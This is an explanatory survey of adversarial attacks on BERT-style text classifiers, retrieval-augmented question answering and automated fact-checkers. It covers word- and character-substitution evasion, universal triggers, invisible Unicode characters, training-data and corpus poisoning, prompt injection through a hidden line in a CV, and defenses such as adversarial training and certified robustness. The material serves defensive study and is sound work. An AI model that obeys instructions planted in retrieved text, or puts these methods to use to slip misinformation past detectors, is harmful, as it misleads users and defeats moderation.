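# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and poisoned retrieval corpora in question answering and fact-checking

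## The systems under attack and the points where an attacker can reach them

Adversarial attacks on language systems deliberately change the text that these systems read, search or learn from, in order to produce a wrong output. The oldest targets are text classifiers, which sort text into fixed categories. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Newer targets are systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker who can add text to those documents can influence the answers without changing the model. Automated fact-checkers are vulnerable to both kinds of attack because they look up evidence about a claim and then use it to classify the claim.

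### From a text to a label

A text classifier assigns one of several predefined labels to a piece of text: a film review is positive or negative, a news item belongs under sports or business. A common design starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, describe how it works. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and accepts at most 512 of them. BERT turns the tokens into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The classifier keeps one vector of 768 numbers, which belongs to a special marker at the front and stands for the whole text. Call it *h*. A matrix *W* converts *h* into one raw score *z* for each label, and a function named softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

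$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = Wh$$

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, as in *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019). Training on texts with known labels sets the values in *W* and adjusts BERT's parameters to raise the log-probability of the correct label. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, Sun and colleagues used this method to reduce the error to about 5.4 percent, and extra pretraining on reviews reduced it further. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) still uses the same softmax layer on a BERT model to detect AI-generated Turkish news.

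Suppose a classifier gives a favorable review raw scores of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. An attacker then swaps two words for near-synonyms, and the scores move to 0.9 and 1.1. The probabilities become 0.45 and 0.55, and the label flips to negative, although a person would find the review as favorable as before. The altered review is called an adversarial example. The training just described does little to prevent such errors because it rewards correct labels on the training texts but does not directly constrain how the classifier labels texts that differ from them by a word or two.

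### From a question to an answer

A system that answers factual questions often needs information that is in neither the question nor the model, so it uses a retriever. The retriever scores the passages in a corpus (the collection of documents it searches) against the query and returns the *k* best, called the top-*k*. Traditional retrievers match keywords, usually with the scoring formula BM25. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) replaced keywords with learned vectors. In their example, a keyword system would have trouble matching a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a helpful passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron".

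Their retriever uses two BERT encoders, *E_Q* for questions and *E_P* for passages. Each produces a vector of 768 numbers, and the similarity of question *q* and passage *p* is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries, then add everything up):

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Training raises this score when the passage is relevant to the question and lowers it when it is not. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Their retriever's top 20 passages included at least one containing the answer for 78.4 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1 percent for BM25.

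Under this formula, a passage's vector does not depend on the question, so an operator can compute all 21 million vectors in advance and encode only the question when it arrives. However, the retriever never processes the question and passage together. Many systems run a reranker, a slower model that does process them together, over the retriever's short list to put the best passages first. An attacker who writes a passage completely determines its vector, and the score does not depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

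*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) joined such a retriever to a model that writes text and named the combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In an invented example, a user asks "When did the Harrow Street bridge open?" and the system searches a corpus of local newspapers and web pages. The query encoder turns the question into a vector. The retriever returns the five passages with the highest scores, and a reranker, if the system has one, reorders them. The program then pastes the passages and the question into a prompt for a language model, which writes "1931". *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) divides this process into six stages because it also includes what happens before the question arrives (collecting, splitting and indexing the sources) and after the model has answered.

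Lewis and colleagues found that an operator can update a RAG system by replacing its documents, without retraining the model. An attacker who gets text into those documents can change the system's answers in the same way. But the system also draws on what the model learned in training. On Natural Questions items where no retrieved document contained the correct answer, it still answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time. A planted passage therefore has to outweigh the other retrieved passages and sometimes the model's own memory.

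### From a claim to a verdict

Fact-checking systems work similarly but produce a verdict on a claim. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification. The standard example is the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the US. Detection selects this claim because it is specific enough to check and worth checking. Retrieval has to find two sentences on different Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other identifying that county as the country's most populous. A model called the verifier takes the claim and this evidence and returns the verdict Supported. Some systems then write a justification explaining how the two sentences together support the claim.

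The example comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset used in much of the research on attacks against fact-checkers. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence checked each claim against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages and labeled it Supported, Refuted, or Not Enough Information (NEI). For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. The dataset contains 185,445 claims.

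FEVER's annotation guidelines were strict about what counts as evidence. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since she could hold both citizenships, so annotators were to choose NEI. Thorne and colleagues also avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. A FEVER verdict is a statement about what a particular corpus supports, so the correct verdict may change if the corpus does.

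Under FEVER's main metric, the FEVER score, a system earns credit for a Supported or Refuted claim only if it gives the correct label and returns at least one complete set of evidence sentences. A system that calls the riots claim Supported but returns only the sentence about the riots gets no credit. NEI claims need no evidence, so a program that always answers NEI scores 33.33 percent on the balanced test set. Requiring evidence lowered scores sharply at first, and the original FEVER system fell from 50.91 percent on labels alone to 31.87 percent once evidence counted. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report that the best team in a competition later that year reached 68.21 percent on labels and a FEVER score of 64.21. These figures are now old, but evidence is still worth scoring separately because a system can arrive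 at the right label for a poor reason.

FEVER makes it easy for a verifier to ignore its evidence. Annotators tended to produce false claims by inserting negations, so a "not" in the claim strongly suggests the label Refuted. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that, as a result, a classifier given only the claim can do about as well as one that is also given the evidence. A verifier that mostly ignores its evidence will hold up well against false evidence in attack experiments, but that result does not show robustness.

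### Four points of entry

The first place an attacker can reach these systems is the input. An evasion attack changes what a trained model reads without changing the model. An attacker might reword a review or spam message to fool a classifier, often by replacing single words, or reword a claim to fool a fact-checker. Liu and colleagues catalogue 38 attacks on claims and only 13 on evidence, so the research has focused more on the input.

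An attacker can also plant examples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves, which is called training-data poisoning. Classifiers, retrievers, rerankers and verifiers are all possible targets because they all learn from data. The attacker must act before training ends, and the damage then remains in the model's parameters.

The third point of attack is the corpus, the documents a system searches when it answers. Corpus poisoning adds or alters text there without changing the model's parameters. The attacker can plant false passages, or camouflage true ones by altering them until the retriever no longer finds them or they no longer settle the matter. Access is often easy. For example, anyone can edit Wikipedia, the corpus for FEVER and many question-answering experiments. Of the 64 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 study attacks that work mainly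 by planting content before retrieval. Corrupting training data is also called poisoning, but repairing it may require retraining the model, whereas an operator who finds a poisoned passage in a corpus can delete it.

An attacker can also put instructions in retrieved text. In a prompt injection, untrusted content contains a command that the language model follows as if the operator had issued it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them.

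An attacker can use the same route to plant false content instead of instructions. A filter that looks for commands will miss a passage falsely stating that the Harrow Street bridge opened in 1948, because the passage contains no commands. Researchers disagree on whether to classify this as prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues list the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, treat the two as separate because one attack plants instructions and the other plants knowledge. The second view is more useful for defense. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop prompt injection but leave the false date as effective as before, since the system is designed to use what the passages state.

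### Access, budget and success

The NIST taxonomy classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, but may be able to submit queries and see the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box experiments estimate the worst case, while black-box experiments come closer to what an outsider could do. Small differences in access matter a good deal. For example, an attacker who sees probabilities can tell that a substitution helped if the original label's probability falls from 0.82 to 0.70, but one who sees only labels learns nothing until the label changes.

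In a pipeline, "white-box" and "black-box" can also refer to access to different components. Zou and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the attacker has the retriever's parameters. In both of their settings, the attacker cannot see the existing corpus or query the language model, and in the black-box setting the attacker cannot query the retriever either. "Black-box attacks" in two papers can therefore involve quite different attackers. The attacker's knowledge of the target question matters too, because it is easier to prepare a passage for one known question than for every question people might later ask about a topic.

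The poisoning budget is the amount of text an attacker may plant. Zou and colleagues allow five passages per target question in a corpus of 2,681,468, or about 0.0002 percent. Their system passes only the top *k* = 5 passages to the language model, so five planted passages can in principle fill everything the model reads. The ratio of the budget to *k* is therefore more informative for judging an attack than its ratio to the corpus, which makes this attack look more remarkable than it is.

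The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. It differs from both the error rate and the retrieval rate. Even without an attack, the default system in those experiments answered only 70 percent of the target questions from Natural Questions correctly, so an error rate would include mistakes the attacker did not cause. Suppose an attacker picks ten questions, including the one about the bridge, chooses a false answer for each and plants one passage per question. The invented results below compare three ways of writing those passages.

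| What each planted passage contains | Questions for which the retriever returns it | Questions for which the model gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question, repeated, with no answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The false answer, in wording close to the question | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The false answer, in wording far from the question | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A passage that only repeats the question is always retrieved but never succeeds, because it contains nothing false for the model to repeat. A passage worded very differently from the question succeeds whenever it is retrieved, but the retriever seldom returns it. If the model never gives the attacker's answer without the passage, the success rate is the probability that the retriever returns the passage multiplied by the probability that the model then gives the passage's answer. For the middle row, that is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

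Measurements also show that a planted passage can be retrieved without changing the answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the target questions from Natural Questions, the retriever returned every copy, but the attack succeeded only 3 percent of the time. The retriever returned only about half of the false statements they planted without the question attached, yet that attack succeeded for 69 percent of the questions. With five planted passages per question, retrieving one or two can be enough for the attack to succeed.

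In fact-checking, an attack usually also has to produce a particular wrong verdict. If the attacker wants a true claim Refuted and the planted passages only confuse the verifier into answering NEI, the attack has failed even though the system has lost accuracy. The FEVER score can fall even when label accuracy is unchanged and the attack has failed, because planted passages can push the genuine evidence out of the top-*k* while the verifier still gives the right label.

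### A classifier whose input strangers can write

Attacks on text classifiers and on retrieval corpora are both relevant to the last stage of a fact-checker, the verifier. Every team that described its system for the 2018 FEVER competition built the verifier as a supervised classifier. The winning team joined the selected evidence sentences into a single string and gave it, with the claim, to a model that chose among three labels. Lewis and colleagues instead had their text generator produce a single token, one for each verdict. Either way, the verifier maps a text to probabilities over Supported, Refuted and NEI, much as a sentiment classifier maps a review to probabilities over positive and negative. But the verifier's input combines the claim with text from a corpus that other people may be able to edit.

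A verifier can therefore fail as any classifier can, when small changes to the evidence flip its verdict even though a person would read the evidence the same way. It can also reach a wrong verdict by correctly interpreting evidence that is false. FEVER's annotators had to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim, and a verifier trained on their labels learns to do the same. If a fluent, false passage contradicts a true claim, the verifier has been trained to return Refuted. Making it interpret evidence more accurately would help against the first failure but do little about the second.

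## Small changes to a text that make a classifier misread it

An evasion attack on a text classifier is a search problem. The attacker starts from a text *x* that the classifier *F* labels correctly and looks for a text *x′* that means the same but receives a different label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state this as two conditions:

$$F(x') \neq F(x), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x', x) \ge \varepsilon$$

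Sim scores how similar the two texts are, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. An attacker who needs a particular wrong label *t*, such as a spammer whose message must pass as legitimate, replaces the first condition with *F*(*x′*) = *t*.

Most single edits leave the label as it was, so a search program needs a quantity that it can improve step by step. The usual choice is the loss *L*, which grows as the probability of the correct label *y* falls. The attack then becomes a constrained optimization problem:

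$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} L(x', y)$$

The set *N*(*x*) contains every text that meets the attacker's constraints. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, 2020) sort these constraints into four kinds: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, differ in few characters and not look tampered with. The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. Someone who alters a pirated PDF to get it past a filter does not need to hide the changes, because downloaders know about them and do not mind.

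### Why words are harder to change than pixels

Researchers first found adversarial examples for neural networks in images. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, so a program can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss without a viewer noticing. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, explain why this fails for text. Readers can see every replaced word. A program can also move the vector that represents "good" slightly, but the new point usually belongs to no word, and the nearest real word may not fit the sentence.

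An attacker also can't try every combination of changes. If each of 20 words in a sentence can stay as it is or be replaced by one of five acceptable synonyms, there are 6²⁰ possible versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The main attacks therefore differ in how they search these versions, and also in which versions they allow.

### Ways to search

An attacker who can see inside the model can still use the gradient, as long as it serves only to choose among real characters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a row of zeros with a single one at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character *a* with character *b* moves the one from place *a* to place *b*. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the difference between two derivatives:

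$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these derivatives for every position and every character. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single replacements, and without the gradient the attacker would have to run the classifier on each one. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps the few most promising altered texts after each step and computes new gradients for them.

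Ebrahimi and colleagues used their HotFlip attack on a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four categories. The attack fooled it on more than 90 percent of the items, even when the classifier had to give the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 for the attack to count as a success. When a probability of 0.5 was enough, the attack changed 4.18 percent of the characters on average. The classifier was fragile because a typo can greatly change the vector that represents a word. For example, with an exclamation mark inserted in "past", the word with the closest vector was "pasturing". The changes affected people much less, lowering the median accuracy of crowd workers only from 87.49 to 85.71 percent.

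Ebrahimi and colleagues found it harder to fool the classifier by changing whole words. They swapped a word only for one with a similar vector and the same part of speech, and they left function words alone. Under those rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 film-review sentences, 2 percent of those it had labeled correctly.

Later word-replacement attacks had far higher reported success rates and needed much less access to the classifier. Alzantot and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. Their program makes 60 altered copies of a text, replacing one word in each with a close neighbor among word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and move antonyms apart. It uses a language model to discard replacements that do not fit the context. The program then combines pairs of copies, favoring those closest to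 getting the wrong label. Each new copy takes every word at random from one of the two and then receives one more replacement. Within 20 rounds, this genetic search flipped the labels of 97 percent of IMDb film reviews while changing 14.7 percent of their words. A simpler version that made one replacement after another flipped 52 percent.

The same search succeeded on 70 percent of examples from SNLI, a dataset for textual entailment. A model for this task takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither, which is close to what a fact-checking verifier does. SNLI's second sentences average nine words, so the search has few words to change.

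Genetic search needs thousands of queries. Jin and colleagues reduced the number with TextFooler, an attack that first ranks words by how far the probability of the correct label falls when each is deleted. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and drops any that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise TextFooler keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 90.9 to 13.6 percent, using 1,134 queries per review and changing 6.1 percent of the words. Ranking the words first makes the attack much more effective. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 11.5 percent under the full attack and 68.3 percent when the attack picked words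 at random.

TextFooler's synonym list takes no account of the surrounding sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, instead took replacements from BERT itself, which learned during its original training to predict missing words from context. Their attack ranks words by masking them, that is, by putting a marker for a missing word in their place. The importance of word *w* in sentence *S* is the correct label's score before masking minus its score after:

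$$I_w = p(y \mid S) - p(y \mid S_{\setminus w})$$

Li and colleagues subtract the raw scores that go into softmax, but this example uses probabilities because they are easier to follow. A classifier labels the invented sentence "The plot is thin, yet the acting is superb" positive with a probability of 0.88.

| Masked word | Probability of "positive" after masking | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.41 | 0.47 |
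| acting | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| plot | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.07 |

The attack starts with "superb". Suppose BERT proposes "excellent", which lowers the probability of the positive label to 0.83, and "impressive", which lowers it to 0.61. Neither flips the label, so the program keeps "impressive" and moves on to "acting". Replacing "acting" with "performance" lowers the probability to 0.46, and the classifier now labels "The plot is thin, yet the performance is impressive" as negative. "Thin" has a negative importance because masking it raises the probability of the correct label, so an attacker gains nothing by starting there.

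Li and colleagues' attack leaves the original word in the sentence when BERT proposes replacements. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the input would favor a word for a cat over "dog". BERT still often proposes antonyms, which Li and colleagues remove with a dictionary for sentiment tasks. On IMDb, their attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.4 percent while changing 4.4 percent of the words. It used 454 queries, less than half as many as TextFooler.

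### Triggers and invisible characters

All of these attacks start a new search for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string of words *s* that produces the wrong label *t* in front of any text from a dataset *D*:

$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[ L(s \oplus x,\; t) \right]$$

Here ⊕ joins the trigger to the text, and the loss is now small when the model gives the attacker's label. The search starts with a repeated filler word and uses HotFlip's approximation, averaged over a batch of texts, to choose replacement tokens. Only the search requires white-box access. Anyone can then paste the finished trigger in front of a text without querying the model.

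Adding three unrelated words to positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. On SNLI, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49 to 0.03 percent. The same word reduced the accuracy of a model that wasn't used to find it from 90.88 to 0.50 percent. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset, in which such words tend to appear in pairs labelled Contradiction. Models can use negation in FEVER's claims as a similar shortcut. Added words of this kind, known as triggers, also work against fact-checkers.

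Such triggers probably don't satisfy the condition on meaning. Putting "nobody" in front of a statement about a sleeping man makes it ungrammatical, and a reader might well take it for a denial. The sentiment triggers are nonsense, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple heuristics can detect them. The paper aims for triggers that read naturally.

Changes to a text's characters can leave it looking the same to a human reader. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a", but a computer stores it under a different code, so a tokenizer may break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. A zero-width space splits a word for the program but is invisible on the screen. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) also used control characters that make the displayed text differ from the stored text in order or content. They found that one such insertion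 could noticeably weaken a vulnerable model and that three could disable most of the models they tested.

These changes leave the displayed sentence looking the same, so its meaning doesn't change for readers. They are also the easiest to counter, because a program can convert look-alike characters to a standard form and strip invisible ones before the text reaches the classifier. Stripping them takes some care, since Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters in ordinary spelling.

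### Does the meaning survive?

It is much harder to check that word substitutions preserve meaning, and researchers have reached different results by asking people different questions. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3 percent of the responses matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for original and altered texts agreed 92 percent of the time for film reviews and 85 percent for SNLI, an entailment dataset. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, people's accuracy after the attack fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on IMDb and from 0.90 to 0.70 on MNLI, another entailment dataset. Some of the attack's apparent success on entailment therefore comes from sentences that people could no longer label correctly either.

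Morris and colleagues suspected that raters will call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Judges who saw real and altered review sentences in random order told them apart 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one example counted as a success for TextFooler, a "riveting" film became "baffling" and its "ride" became a "motorbike", so a classifier could reasonably label the new version negative.

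Part of the disagreement arises because a text's meaning can change without changing its correct label. An altered review can still be clearly favorable, so volunteers can agree about its sentiment while other raters say its meaning has changed. The reverse is also possible. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that dates English prose, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In entailment and fact-checking, meaning and label are hard to separate because the label depends on exactly what the sentence says. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a sentence about a running kid in a red hat entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", although "kid" and "girl" are close neighbors in most word-vector spaces.

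Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints to see how much the loose ones had contributed to its success. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 for each pair of words and 0.98 for the whole sentence, thresholds they had chosen with human raters, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The average ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4, and judges could spot altered sentences only 58.8 percent of the time. The attack success rate fell from 85.0 to 13.9 percent on IMDb, from 93.2 to 5.3 percent on Yelp reviews and from 95.1 to 14.8 percent on MNLI. Most of the drop on IMDb came from the threshold on word pairs. Removing it raised the success rate to 87.1 percent, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0 percent.

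In the same experiment, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler under equal constraints, at 95.0 against 91.1 percent with loose constraints and 12.0 against 10.6 percent with strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher success rate in the earlier published comparison came from accepting worse synonyms.

BERT may still be vulnerable even when attacks fail under strict similarity thresholds. A threshold of 0.98 removes bad examples, but it also removes faithful paraphrases that the sentence encoder scores at 0.95. A search can also miss adversarial examples that exist. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote the attacks and fooled the classifier 49 percent of the time, even when they had to keep the sentiment and make the text sound natural. That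 figure is not directly comparable with the results under strict thresholds, since people decided for themselves what sounded natural, but it suggests that automatic synonym swaps miss many usable changes.

Language models can now search for those changes. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) found that people's judgments of altered texts were closer to their judgments of the originals when a language model made the changes than when TextFooler did. With all constraints applied, the language model's attacks on BERT succeeded 31.4 to 76.0 percent of the time across three tests. The low success rates under strict rules in 2020 were therefore due at least as much to the crudeness of synonym swapping as to the strength of the classifiers.

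### Attacks on credibility classifiers

Classifiers that look for misinformation face people with a reason to evade them. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark for this case and named it BODEGA. They did not want to fix a similarity threshold in advance, since nobody knows how many word swaps a news story can take before its credibility changes. Instead, they multiply three scores between 0 and 1:

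$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. A model trained on human judgments produces the semantic score, and the character score falls with the number of insertions, deletions and replacements between the two texts. The three values are multiplied, so an example that changes the label and has scores of 0.72 and 0.95 on the other two measures gets 0.68, and any example that leaves the label unchanged gets 0. The final score is the average over about 400 texts per task.

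The four tasks are to recognize hyperpartisan news articles, propaganda sentences, rumors in Twitter threads and FEVER claims that the evidence refutes. The FEVER task leaves out claims labeled "not enough info" and lets the attacker edit both the claim and the evidence. Attackers see the classifier's confidence and can send unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues admit that real platforms currently offer less access than this.

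Of the eight attacks tested, BERT-Attack scored best on every task except propaganda, where the genetic search scored higher. In fact-checking, BERT-Attack flipped 83 percent of the labels with about 153 queries each. A method that only altered characters made smaller edits but flipped at most a third of the labels on any task. Rumors were the hardest to attack, perhaps because a thread contains many posts, each with its own clue.

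Przybyła and colleagues also tested whether larger models resist attacks better. They compared BERT with 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google, which they trained as classifiers. The table gives the best attack's BODEGA score, so a lower number means a more robust classifier. "Any change" counts every changed label, while "passed as credible" counts only non-credible texts that the classifier had caught before the attack.

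| Task | BERT, any change | Gemma 7B, any change | BERT, passed as credible | Gemma 7B, passed as credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumors | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The figures from Przybyła and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that newer, larger models are often more vulnerable. They cite the 27 percent higher attack score against Gemma 7B than against BERT in fact-checking. But Gemma was clearly more robust on hyperpartisan news, and on propaganda the order depends on the attacker's goal. The models also differed in more than size, because Gemma was trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters at reduced numerical precision. In fact-checking, however, Gemma was easier to fool for both attacker goals, even though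 it was more accurate than BERT on ordinary texts, with an F-score of 0.97 against 0.94.

A failed attack can still get a high BODEGA score. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-scoring examples from each task, all produced by BERT-Attack against a small, weak classifier. The original label still applied in 82.5 percent of them, but in 5 of the 20 fact-checking examples the meaning had changed substantially. In one, the attack changed the year given for the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. Changing one character kept the similarity scores high, but it made the claim false, so the classifier's new label was correct. Eight other fact-checking examples were misclassified after trivial edits, such as replacing a comma with a question mark.

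Gemma dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence about the models that companies now use to moderate content. Many of these models classify text by following an instruction, without any task-specific training. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks such models with two automated pipelines, in which a language model writes the altered texts. The resulting examples also fooled models that were not used in the attack. An outsider can therefore prepare a text against one model and try it on another without sending the target hundreds of suspicious queries. The older word swaps transferred less reliably. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDb reviews that had fooled a simpler network, it still labeled 87.9 percent of them correctly.

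People who spread misinformation can use the same tools. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) ran such an attack on BODEGA's tasks. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describe research in which language models rewrite a deceptive claim's style, sentiment or signs of credibility, while keeping its content, until detectors no longer recognize it. Such rewriting can change every word, so a defense designed for a few swapped synonyms does not cover it.

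### Training on adversarial examples

The most direct defense is to show the classifier adversarial examples with their correct labels during training. In the ideal form, training looks for parameters θ that do well even on the worst text in each neighborhood:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in N(x)} L_\theta(x', y) \right]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum over quadrillions of texts, so researchers approximate it with an attack. They either generate adversarial examples once and add them to the training set or generate new ones against the current model during training. The second method takes more compute because every training step includes an attack.

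Training a classifier on adversarial examples has had widely varying results. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated fresh HotFlip examples throughout training. The attack's success rate fell from 98.16 to 69.32 percent, and the error rate on unaltered news items fell slightly, from 8.27 to 7.65 percent. Li and colleagues trained BERT further on examples they had generated beforehand. Its accuracy on MNLI under attack rose from 7.9 to 23.1 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 85.1 to 84.6 percent. The attack overturned about 73 percent of correct answers, compared with 91 percent before the extra training. Jin and colleagues saw a smaller gain in accuracy under attack on film reviews, from 11.5 to 18.7 percent.

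Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to the IMDb training set, but the retrained model was no more robust. It labeled those 1,000 almost perfectly, but the attack still produced others that fooled it. Morris and colleagues also found no significant gain in robustness, whether they trained on TextFooler's examples or on their own stricter ones. Training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, as one would expect if some of the altered texts no longer matched their labels.

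Adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection, since a stronger search than the one used in training may still succeed. Ebrahimi and colleagues saved time in training by making all the changes to a text after a single gradient computation. Their test attack, which searched step by step, still fooled the trained classifier on most texts.

### Proving that no substitution works

Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of a search for attacks. A certificate for a text *x* guarantees that the classifier gives every text in *N*(*x*) the same label, including texts that no attack has tried. *N*(*x*) contains too many texts to check one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once.

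For example, suppose a simple classifier adds up one number for each word, and "positive" leads "negative" by 1.5 points. An attacker may replace two words with permitted synonyms, which can lower the lead by at most 0.4 points for the first word and 0.6 for the second. The lead cannot fall below 0.5, so no combination of permitted synonyms can change the label. If the attacker may also replace a third word, lowering the lead by up to another 0.7, the lead could fall to −0.2, and the label cannot be certified as safe.

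Interval bound propagation extends this calculation to neural networks. It computes the lowest and highest values that any permitted change could give each number entering the network, then carries these ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label still exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, the text is certified. Morris and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Huang and colleagues that uses this technique to protect against changes within a set edit distance.

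The ranges are cautious because they allow for each number reaching its worst value independently of the others, although no real sentence may produce that combination. The resulting overestimate grows from layer to layer, so many texts receive no certificate even though no permitted change would flip their label. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this makes it less sensitive to words in general and usually lowers its accuracy somewhat on ordinary texts.

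A second approach treats the network as a black box. *S-GBT* (2026) cites one such method, SAFER by Ye, Gong and Liu, as a predecessor. SAFER makes many copies of a text, replaces words in them with random synonyms, and takes the label the classifier gives most often. If two texts differ by a few permitted swaps, their random copies overlap heavily, so a large enough majority for one text guarantees the same label for the other. This works with any classifier, but each decision requires many runs, and the guarantee holds only with high statistical confidence. A variant hides random words instead of replacing them. Its guarantee covers changes to a limited number of words and does not depend on a synonym list, but the classifier has to judge texts with many words missing.

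Newer work tries to directly limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) does this with a "growth bound matrix", and *S-GBT* develops the idea into a certification method.

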